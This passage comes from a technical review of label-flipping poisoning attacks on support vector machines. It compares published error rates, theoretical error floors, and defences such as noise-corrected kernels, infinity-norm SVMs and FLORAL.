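No attack did the most damage in every 2015 test. Against an RBF SVM on the straight data, ALFA-tilt raised the error from 2.25% to 16.375%, correlated clusters raised it to 11.875%, and furthest-first raised it to only 2.375%. A linear SVM on the curved data had an error of 25.5% before any attack, because no straight line fits a parabola. The most damaging attacks raised that error to only 27.5%, while ALFA-tilt and nearest-first lowered it to 25%. In the equivalent 2012 test, ALFA raised the error from 23.5% to 48%.

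Paudice and colleagues reported error ratios, which are harder to convert to points per flip because the result depends on the clean error. With 20 of 100 labels flipped, greedy selection multiplied the average error by 2.8 on a breast cancer dataset, 6.0 on handwritten digits and 4.5 on spam. On spam, the attack added about 0.9 percentage points per flip if the clean error was 5%, or 1.75 if it was 10%.

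### How many flips make an SVM useless

The 2012 results on ten real datasets use a different measure, the share of labels an attacker has to flip to reach 50% test error, so a lower share means a better attack. These are the averages over the ten datasets with 200 training examples:

| Kernel | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 41.6% | 70.8% | 27.5% | 27.3% |
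| RBF | 26.9% | 62.9% | 17.2% | 11.0% |

Against RBF SVMs, ALFA needed the fewest flips in all 30 comparisons, which covered ten datasets at three training set sizes. Against linear SVMs it won only 14 of 30, although Xiao, Xiao and Eckert say that it needed fewer flips than the other strategies there too. With 200 training examples, it was the outright winner against linear SVMs on four of the ten datasets. Furthest-first beat it on another four (a9a, connect-4, letter and seismic) and tied with it on gisette. On dna, even random flips did better, needing 42.5% of the labels while ALFA needed 44.2%.

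An attacker has little reason to run ALFA instead of sorting the examples by distance when the target is a linear SVM, but ALFA needs about a third fewer flips against an RBF SVM.

These figures give upper limits on the error added per flip, not exact values, because the clean errors appear only as the starting points of curves. On satimage with a linear kernel, ALFA had to flip 51 of 200 labels (25.5%). The error can't have risen by more than 50 points, so each flip added at most about one point on average.

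The measure also makes attacks look stronger on SVMs that were already inaccurate. On covtype, ALFA brought an RBF SVM to 50% error by flipping 2.2% of the labels, which is between four and five flips. But about 13 random flips were also enough, because that SVM was one of the three mentioned earlier that seem to have started with an error of 35% or more. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert say that flipping 20 of 200 labels brings RBF SVMs to 50% error on "many data sets". That happened on five of the ten, including the three with high initial error.

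Training set size matters too, mainly for RBF SVMs. Against RBF SVMs trained on 100, 200 and 300 examples, ALFA needed on average 8, 22 and 38 flips. Against linear SVMs, it needed on average 30, 55 and 78. Experiments on small samples therefore exaggerate the damage the same percentage of flips would do to an RBF SVM trained on more data.

### Results with tuned SVMs

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues drew 500 examples from each of five datasets for their tuned SVMs. They report that with 20% of the labels flipped, their four designed attacks almost reached 50% error, while furthest-first, nearest-first and random flips hardly reached 30%. If the attacks flipped 100 of the 500 labels, they added at most half a percentage point of error per flip, or 2.5 points per 1% of labels.

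That summary slightly overstates how well the designed attacks work, because different attacks did well on different datasets. Correlated clusters came close to 50% error on dna and seismic with an RBF kernel, and ALFA and ALFA-tilt did similarly well on acoustic and ijcnn1. An attacker who picks one method in advance should expect to do worse than the best of the four.

Four of the five datasets also appear in the 2012 study, which allows a rough comparison:

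| Dataset (RBF kernel) | Share ALFA needed for 50% error, 2012, C = 1 | C chosen in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| dna | 17.0% | 1 |
| ijcnn1 | 8.4% | 64 |
| seismic | 7.4% | 8 |
| acoustic | 7.1% | 8 |

In 2015 the best attacks needed to flip about 20% of the labels on all four datasets. The two studies nearly agree on dna, the one dataset where cross-validation also chose C = 1. On the other three, attacks on the untuned SVMs of 2012 needed less than half as many flips. Some of that gap comes from the smaller training sets (200 examples in 2012 against 500 in 2015), so tuning doesn't explain all of it.

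### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| Experiment | Training examples | Labels flipped | Random baseline | Error measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, two features | 100 | 20% | apparently one draw | 800 new points |
| 2012, ten real datasets | 100 to 300 | up to the 50% error mark | average of 60 runs | 800 new points, classes balanced |
| 2015, two features | 200 | 10% | best of ten draws | 800 new points |
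| 2015, five real datasets | 500 | up to 20% | best of ten draws | 500 new points |
| 2017, W8a | 10,000 | 30% | best of 50 draws | the training points |

The flip rate probably explains most of the difference between ALFA's 1.00 points of error per 1% of labels flipped in 2012 and its 0.26 in 2015, both against linear SVMs on straight data. Error doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of flips. In the four-corner example (25 training points per corner, positive on the right), suppose C = 0.01 and the attacker splits the flips evenly between the top right and bottom left corners. With 24 flips, the linear SVM still classifies every corner correctly. With 26, it gets both of those corners wrong, and its error is 50%, or 1.9 points per flip.

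Error rises less abruptly on real data, where the points don't sit in four piles, but the first few flips still do little when correctly labelled neighbours outweigh them. A study that stops at 10% flipped labels can therefore make an attack look weak even if it would do severe damage at 20%. Averages such as "one point per flip" hold only near the budget at which they were measured.

Random baselines also differ a lot. If the damage from random flips had a standard deviation of two points, keeping the most damaging of ten sets would by itself add about three points, almost all of the 3.25 that the 2015 random baseline added to the linear SVM's error on straight data. That baseline beat ALFA, with an error of 5.5% against 4.875%, but the difference is five mistakes (44 against 39) on one set of 800 test points, and a second sample could easily reverse the order. Zhao and colleagues took the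 best of 50 runs for both PGA and the random baseline, which is fairer, though an attack with a random start gains more from repetition than one without.

The results for furthest-first against RBF SVMs also conflict on the two-feature data. With 20 flips, it raised the error on straight data from 3.2% to 26.5% in the 2012 paper, but only from 2.25% to 2.375% in the 2015 study. The 2015 flip rate was half the 2012 rate, which may explain part of the difference. Kernel width may explain more, since a very wide RBF kernel behaves almost like a linear one and gives distant points more influence. This is a guess, because the 2012 paper doesn't state its γ to compare with the 0.5 used in 2015.

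Results for untargeted flips vary even more. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, where the flips appear to be untargeted, a linear SVM on handwritten digits lost 0.55 points of accuracy per 1% of labels flipped, a much higher rate than for random flips in the 2012 experiments on straight data. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), an SVM's accuracy barely changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong.

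The 60% result must come from data with more than two classes. Swapping the two labels throughout a training set reverses the SVM's predictions, so a two-class SVM that was barely affected by 40% random flips would have its predictions reversed at 60%. With ten classes, if 60% of a class's labels are flipped evenly to the other nine, 40% of its examples keep the correct label and each wrong label gets under 7%, so the correct label is still by far the most common. We can therefore infer almost nothing about a two-class SVM from results like this.

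### The error that no learner can rule out

The experiments above show how much damage particular attacks did to particular SVMs. Learning theorists have instead studied the lowest error that a learning algorithm can guarantee when an adversary corrupts a share η of the training data.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues quote two figures for the error, η/(1-η) for "stochastic" label noise and 2η for adversarial label noise. "Stochastic" is misleading, because the first figure comes from Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, where chance decides only which examples an adversary gets to corrupt, with probability η for each. The adversary can replace those examples with anything, features included. It knows the true classifier, the data distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power.

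Truly random label noise is a separate model with no such error floor. Kearns and Li call it classification noise and describe it as more benign. Blanc and colleagues note that many efficient algorithms can learn to any desired accuracy under it, as long as the noise rate stays below one half.

The 2η result comes from *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999). Its adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace, and can give the replacements any features and any label. A label-flipping attacker also chooses the examples but can't change their features. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) states that the same lower bound still applies to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input.

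The reason for both floors is that the adversary can create a tie. Take 100 training examples and η = 20%, and suppose that one particular input, x*, turns up again and again in the data:

- Under Kearns and Li's rules, let x* make up 25 of the 100 examples. The adversary gets 20 random examples to corrupt, about five of which are copies of x*. That leaves 20 copies with the correct label, and the adversary turns all 20 corrupted examples into copies of x* with the wrong label. The learner sees 20 votes each way. If it picks the wrong one, it errs on 25% of future inputs.
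- A label-flipping attacker can do this when x* makes up 40 of the examples, by flipping the labels of 20 copies. The learner again sees 20 votes each way, but a wrong guess now costs 40%.

Choosing which examples to flip helps the attacker because each flip then removes a correct label from x* and adds a wrong one. When the examples are chosen at random, most flips remove correct labels from inputs that don't matter.

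A classifier that tosses a coin for x* errs on it only half the time, whichever label is correct. Blanc works out how far this kind of randomisation lowers each floor:

| Noise model | Who picks the examples | What changes | Floor, fixed answers | At η = 20% | Floor, randomised answers | At η = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | chance | labels | none | 0% | none | 0% |
| Malicious noise (Kearns and Li) | chance | features and labels | η/(1-η) | 25% | half of η/(1-η) | 12.5% |
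| Nasty noise (Bshouty and colleagues) | adversary | features and labels | 2η | 40% | 1.5η | 30% |
| Nasty label noise | adversary | labels | 2η | 40% | η | 20% |

The bottom row describes the attacker in this literature almost exactly, except that the share of corrupted labels varies a little around η instead of the number being fixed at L. Blanc also shows that only heavily repeated inputs like x* prevent learners with fixed answers from doing better. Where the data has none, which is typical of continuous features, the best possible learner can get close to an error of η without randomizing its predictions. But that learner combines majority votes of several classifiers, so the guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary SVM.

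These lower bounds describe the hardest problem an adversary could construct, and an SVM can do much better on an easier dataset. In the straight 2015 data, correlated clusters flipped 10% of the labels and produced an error of 10%, half of 2η. ALFA produced less than 5%. Neither result contradicts the theory or shows that the attacks were poor. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues write that the test error "can be shown to be lower bounded" by these formulas, which is true of the worst case over all problems but not of every dataset.

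An adversary's freedom to choose which examples to corrupt can matter more than the gap between 25% and 40% suggests. Blanc and colleagues compare adversaries with and without this freedom when the learner must run in a reasonable time. If the learner must work for any data distribution, the freedom makes essentially no difference to the noise rate it can tolerate. If the learner is built for one known distribution, there are problems where it can handle a given rate of malicious noise but fails at a small fraction of that rate once the adversary can choose which examples to corrupt. This fraction can be arbitrarily small, assuming that standard cryptography is secure.

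### Two points per 1% of labels

Two is also the most points of training error, measured against the original labels, that an attacker can add per 1% of labels flipped if the learner, unlike an SVM, picks the classifier with the fewest training errors. Suppose the classifier it learns from clean labels gets a share e of the training examples wrong. After an attacker flips a share η of the labels, that classifier disagrees with at most e + η of them, so the learner will only switch to a classifier that disagrees with no more than that. Going back to the original labels adds at most another η, so the new classifier is wrong on at most e + 2η of the examples, whichever labels the attacker flips.

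The strongest attacks in the first table come close to this limit, with 1.79 for ALFA in 2012 and 1.93 for correlated clusters, and PGA is right at it with 2.00. In the PGA experiment, 30% of the labels were flipped and the poisoned SVM got 30% of the original labels right, so it could match at most 60% of the tainted labels. The clean SVM, with 90% accuracy, still matched at least 60% of them. A learner that minimized the number of training errors would have had no reason to leave the clean boundary, so the hinge loss probably caused much of the damage.

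An SVM has no such ceiling, because a single flipped point can have a very large hinge loss. Take ten training examples with one feature: five at 1 and one at 20, all labelled +1, and four at -1 labelled -1. With a linear kernel and C = 1, the clean SVM is f(x) = x and makes no mistakes. If the attacker flips the label at 20, retraining gives f(x) = (21 - 2x)/19, which predicts +1 for everything below 10.5. On clean test data split evenly between 1 and -1, the error rises from 0% to 50%, or five points per 1% of labels flipped. The error-counting learner would keep its boundary near 0 and make one training mistake.

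A defender would probably notice a point at 20 among points at 1 and -1, and scaling the features or removing outliers would weaken this attack. But a few flipped labels can do a lot of damage without such an obvious outlier. In the exact worst-case results for a graph network on the Cora-ML data, described earlier, flipping two of 20 labels could change 44% of the predictions at once, or 4.4 points per 1% of labels flipped. This rate counts changed predictions rather than errors, and 20 labels is a tiny training set, but it is more than twice the highest rate in the first table.

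## How the SVM's own settings change the damage

The defender chooses C, the kernel and the training method. The same label flips can do very different amounts of harm depending on those choices.

### What a higher C does to one wrong label

C is the upper bound on every α, so it limits how much a single example can influence the boundary. As C rises, the SVM approaches a hard margin, which allows no training errors.

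Suppose an SVM uses an RBF kernel with γ = 0.5 and no offset. Ten examples labelled +1 are at the same point, and an eleventh is one unit away, so its similarity to each of them is 0.61. The attacker flips the eleventh label to -1.

| C | α of the flipped example | Score at the flipped example | Distance from the ten at which the prediction turns to -1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 2.80 |
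| 1 | 1 | -0.03 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.54 | -1 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.54 | -1 | 0.50 |

At C = 0.1, the ten correct labels outweigh the wrong one. At C = 1, the wrong label narrowly determines the prediction at its own point. At C = 2.54 and above, the SVM fits the wrong label completely, so raising C further changes nothing.

A low C isn't a reliable defence, because it also caps the influence of the correct examples. In the earlier example with five points at 1, four at -1 and one flipped point at 20, a linear SVM without an offset gets both groups wrong at every value of C. The flipped point has a pull of 20C and the nine correct points have a combined pull of 9C, so changing C doesn't change which pull is larger.

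Tuning C is also harder with poisoned data. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, apparently on clean labels, and it picked very low values for the linear SVM on three of their five datasets (0.0078, 0.016 and 0.062). A real defender has to tune on labels the attacker has already altered. Random flips add noise to the validation score of every candidate C, but if the flips form a pattern an SVM can learn, as ALFA's tend to, the score may favour settings that fit the flipped labels.

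### Why a bounded kernel doesn't stop flips

The RBF kernel never exceeds 1, however extreme an example's features are. In earlier theoretical work, Christmann and Steinwart showed that bounded kernels such as this one limit the influence of any small contamination of the training data, and they recommended them for robustness. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues write that their experiments "somehow" contradict this advice, since carefully chosen label flips hurt RBF SVMs badly.

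Their explanation is that a bounded kernel protects against an attacker who can move an example arbitrarily far, but a label flipper can't move examples at all. A linear kernel is already bounded on a fixed training set. For example, if all d features lie between -1 and 1, no kernel value exceeds d. Limiting each point's influence also does little when the attacker can flip many points and make them all push the classifier the same way.

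The RBF kernel may increase the damage, because the attacker can bend a curved boundary in one region without moving all of it. In the 2012 experiments of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert on data with a straight class boundary, the ALFA flips that added 20 percentage points to a linear SVM's error added 29 to an RBF SVM's, raising it from 3.2% to 32.4%. The curved boundary did not help the defender on this data. Where the class boundary is curved, a linear SVM does badly even before an attack, so switching to one isn't much of a defence.

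The value of C at which a flipped label changes the SVM's prediction at its own point depends on kernel width. In the eleven-point example, the threshold is 0.96 at γ = 0.5, about 5 at γ = 0.1, where the kernel is wider, and 0.14 at γ = 2. A wide kernel thus makes it easier for neighbours to override an isolated wrong label. When many labels are wrong, a narrower kernel can help instead. When Bal and colleagues flipped 25% of the Moon labels by furthest-first, the RBF SVM's error with C = 10 was 34.9% at γ = 0.5 and 28.3% at γ = 1, probably because the narrower kernel kept the effect of the flipped regions more local.

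### Correcting the kernel matrix for label noise

Biggio and colleagues proposed a defence in 2011 along with the first attack. The defence assumes that each label flips independently with probability μ and trains the SVM on the average of the Q matrices that such flips would produce.

1. Let s_i be -1 if label i flips and 1 if it doesn't. The average of s_i is (1 - μ) - μ = 1 - 2μ.
2. Flips turn the entry Q_ij into s_i s_j Q_ij.
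3. For two different examples the flips are independent, so the average of s_i s_j is (1 - 2μ)², which equals 1 - 4μ(1 - μ).
4. On the diagonal, s_i² is always 1, so Q_ii doesn't change.

Every off-diagonal entry shrinks to 64% of its value at μ = 0.1, to 36% at μ = 0.2, and to zero at μ = 0.5.

Write c for the shrinking factor. The corrected dual objective is then

½ c Σ α_i α_j Q_ij + ½ (1 - c) Σ K_ii α_i² - Σ α_i

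The new middle term penalises the square of each α, so two examples with α = 1 add half as much penalty as one example with α = 2. The SVM therefore spreads the weight over more examples.

The effect on the eleven-point example depends on C. These are the scores at the flipped example, whose true class is +1:

| C | Ordinary SVM | Corrected, μ = 0.1 | Corrected, μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
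| 1 | -0.03 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 10 or 100 | -1 | -0.42 | 0.26 |

At C = 0.1 all the α's are already at their upper bound, so the correction can't spread them more evenly. This agrees with Biggio and colleagues' tests of SVMs on seven datasets at C = 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, where the correction helped at high C and often didn't at low C.

The corrected SVM assumes that flips are independent, an assumption an attacker has every reason to violate. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert adapted ALFA to the corrected SVM and reported, without giving figures, that the SVM coped with random noise but "still greatly suffers from ALFA". Bal and colleagues later measured the error on Moon with C = 10. With 10% of the labels flipped by ALFA, the corrected SVM's error was 9.3%, against 10.7% for an ordinary SVM. With 25% flipped, it was 27.1% against 25.0%. The correction also raised the error on clean data from 3.2% to 6.0%.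 Bal and colleagues had set μ to match the true share of flipped labels in the poisoned sets, which a real defender wouldn't know.

### The infinity-norm SVM

Demontis and colleagues went after uneven weights more directly. Their infinity-norm SVM scores an input with g(x) = Σ α_i K(x, x_i) + b and minimises

max |α_i| + C Σ max(0, 1 - y_i g(x_i))

The SVM's penalty depends only on its largest weight, so raising the other weights to the same level does not increase it. The labels appear only in the loss, so a flipped example's α can keep the sign it had before the flip. In the eleven-point example, fitting the wrong label would raise the penalty from about 0.1 to 2.5, so the ten correct examples outweigh the flipped one until C reaches about 1.6. Above that, this SVM fits the wrong label as completely as an ordinary one does.

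The theory behind the method motivates it but does not prove that it resists label flips. Demontis and colleagues rely on a result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, who showed that penalising the weights of a linear classifier is equivalent to training it against the worst small change to its inputs. The infinity norm corresponds to sparse changes, and Demontis and colleagues argue that label flips are sparse because they affect few examples. But flipping a label has the same effect on the loss as reversing the sign of the example's whole row of kernel values (and of b), which is a large change to every entry.

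Their clearest test is the 60-point example mentioned earlier, two overlapping clouds of points in which ALFA-tilt flipped 18 labels. They trained four classifiers on it and measured the error on 40 test points:

| Classifier | Clean error | Error after the flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 3% | 60% |
| Label-noise correction | 5% | 48% |
| Least-squares SVM | 3% | 38% |
| Infinity-norm SVM | 3% | 15% |

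The differences are large, but they come from one small dataset in which each test point counts for 2.5 percentage points. If the flips were chosen to tilt the ordinary SVM, the other three also had an advantage because the attack wasn't designed for them.

Demontis and colleagues then tested SVMs on six standard datasets, with C between 0.001 and 100 and up to half the labels flipped. The least-squares and infinity-norm SVMs did best at low C and were the most secure under both random flips and ALFA-tilt, though the best C varied by dataset. The infinity-norm SVM also had the highest accuracy under ALFA-tilt on about 17,000 PDF files, represented by counts of 736 JavaScript functions.

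The comparison with the label-noise correction is less reliable. It set the variance S = μ(1 - μ) to 0.05 and 0.5, but μ(1 - μ) can't exceed 0.25. Taken literally, S = 0.5 reverses the sign of every off-diagonal entry. It may be a slip for μ = 0.5, but that wouldn't be a sensible setting for the defence either.

Spreading the weight across the training examples makes prediction take more computation. If every example has a nonzero α, the SVM must compute a kernel value for each one, while an ordinary SVM can skip its reserve vectors, the examples with α = 0.

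### Training against repeated flips

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues suggested in 2015 that a defender could treat training as a game against a simulated attacker. FLORAL, the defence by Bal and colleagues, does this for kernel SVMs. In each round, the simulated attacker starts from the labels supplied to the defender and uses the largest-alpha rule described earlier to flip k labels chosen at random from the top B examples. The defender then computes the dual objective's gradient, Qα - 1, with the flipped labels and takes one step downhill.

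The defender then moves the α's to the nearest values that lie between 0 and C and satisfy Σ α_i y_i = 0. This shifts the α's of the two classes by the same amount in opposite directions and sets any that fall outside the limits to 0 or C. With C = 1, values of 0.9 and 0.5 for two positive examples and 0.4 for a negative one become 0.57, 0.17 and 0.73.

Bal and colleagues set B to twice k, so the simulated attacker flips the label of each of the top B examples half the time. Over the random choice, the entries of Q that link a top example to an example outside the group average to zero, and those that link two top examples average to nearly zero. Apart from the shift of the α's, a round of FLORAL therefore resembles the 2011 correction with μ = 0.5, applied only to the examples that currently have the most influence.

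FLORAL was tested on the Moon dataset against flips from three published attacks, using 500 training examples, C = 10 and γ = 1. The table shows the error at the end of training. Sanitisation refers to the nearest-neighbour relabelling of Paudice and colleagues.

| Attack | Labels flipped | Ordinary SVM | Sanitisation | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 3.2% | 11.9% | 3.4% |
| ALFA | 5% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
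| | 10% | 10.7% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| | 25% | 25.0% | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| ALFA-tilt | 5% | 6.1% | 10.4% | 4.3% |
| | 10% | 11.4% | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| | 25% | 27.8% | 20.9% | 17.6% |
| LFA | 5% | 3.3% | 12.0% | 4.6% |
| | 10% | 8.2% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| | 25% | 17.8% | 9.4% | 9.7% |

FLORAL helps a good deal against ALFA-tilt and LFA but very little against ALFA. Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL corrects only 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels on Moon datasets poisoned by furthest-first flips. On handwritten 1s and 7s with 25% of the labels flipped by ALFA-tilt, it cut the error from 28.7% to 21.2%. On film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, the improvement was half a percentage point for an SVM trained on features from a language model.

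Accuracy on clean data fell by only 0.2 points on Moon and 0.1 on the digits. However, Bal and colleagues reported the best-performing k for each poisoning level on Moon, and a defender who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned can't choose k that way. Large values of k reduce accuracy on clean data and improve it on heavily poisoned data, so a defender who prepares for a 25% attack should expect to lose more than 0.2 points if no attack comes.

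The paper also lists the highest accuracy each method reached during training. By that measure, FLORAL's error under ALFA-tilt with 25% of labels flipped is 10.7%, compared with 17.6% at the end of training. Finding that peak requires clean test labels, so the final figures are fairer.

Tuning an SVM can reduce its error as much as adding a defence. Under the furthest-first flips described above, with 25% of labels wrong, raising γ from 0.5 to 1 lowered the ordinary SVM's error by 6.6 points, to 28.3%. The FLORAL defence, also at γ = 1, lowered it by a further 5.1 points, to 23.2%.

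All these flips came from attacks that didn't take FLORAL into account. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* groups FLORAL with defences that have failed once attackers adapted to them. The failures it cites are older than FLORAL, so they give reason to expect that FLORAL would also fail against an adapted attack, but they don't show that it does.

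### Tests from 2026

No 2026 test of ALFA, ALFA-tilt or LFA on an ordinary SVM seems to have been published. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* reports that apparently untargeted flips did little extra harm to a linear SVM as their number grew. On handwritten digits, the SVM lost 2.75 points of accuracy with 5% of the labels flipped and 4.95 points with 20% flipped. On pictures of clothing, it lost 6.6 points with 10% flipped and 6.0 points with 20% flipped.

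*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* studies a different choice, in which the learner splits the training set into parts without looking at the labels, trains a classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. One flip can then affect only one vote. Suppose eleven classifiers vote 8 to 3. Under older guarantees, which allow for a single flip switching a classifier, the result is certain to survive only two flips. If switching each of the eight takes 12 flips, the result survives 35. On CIFAR-10, using ten parts and counting the flips each classifier needs guaranteed the prediction for the median test image against up to 26.5% more flips than using 1,000 parts without that count. Those classifiers were equivalent to kernel regression, not SVMs.

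Splitting a small training set among several RBF SVMs could make poisoning easier, because small training sets took proportionally fewer label flips to poison in the 2012 experiments. If the averages from those experiments held for each part, a total of 24 ALFA flips would ruin three SVMs trained on 100 examples each, while ruining a single SVM trained on all 300 would take 38.
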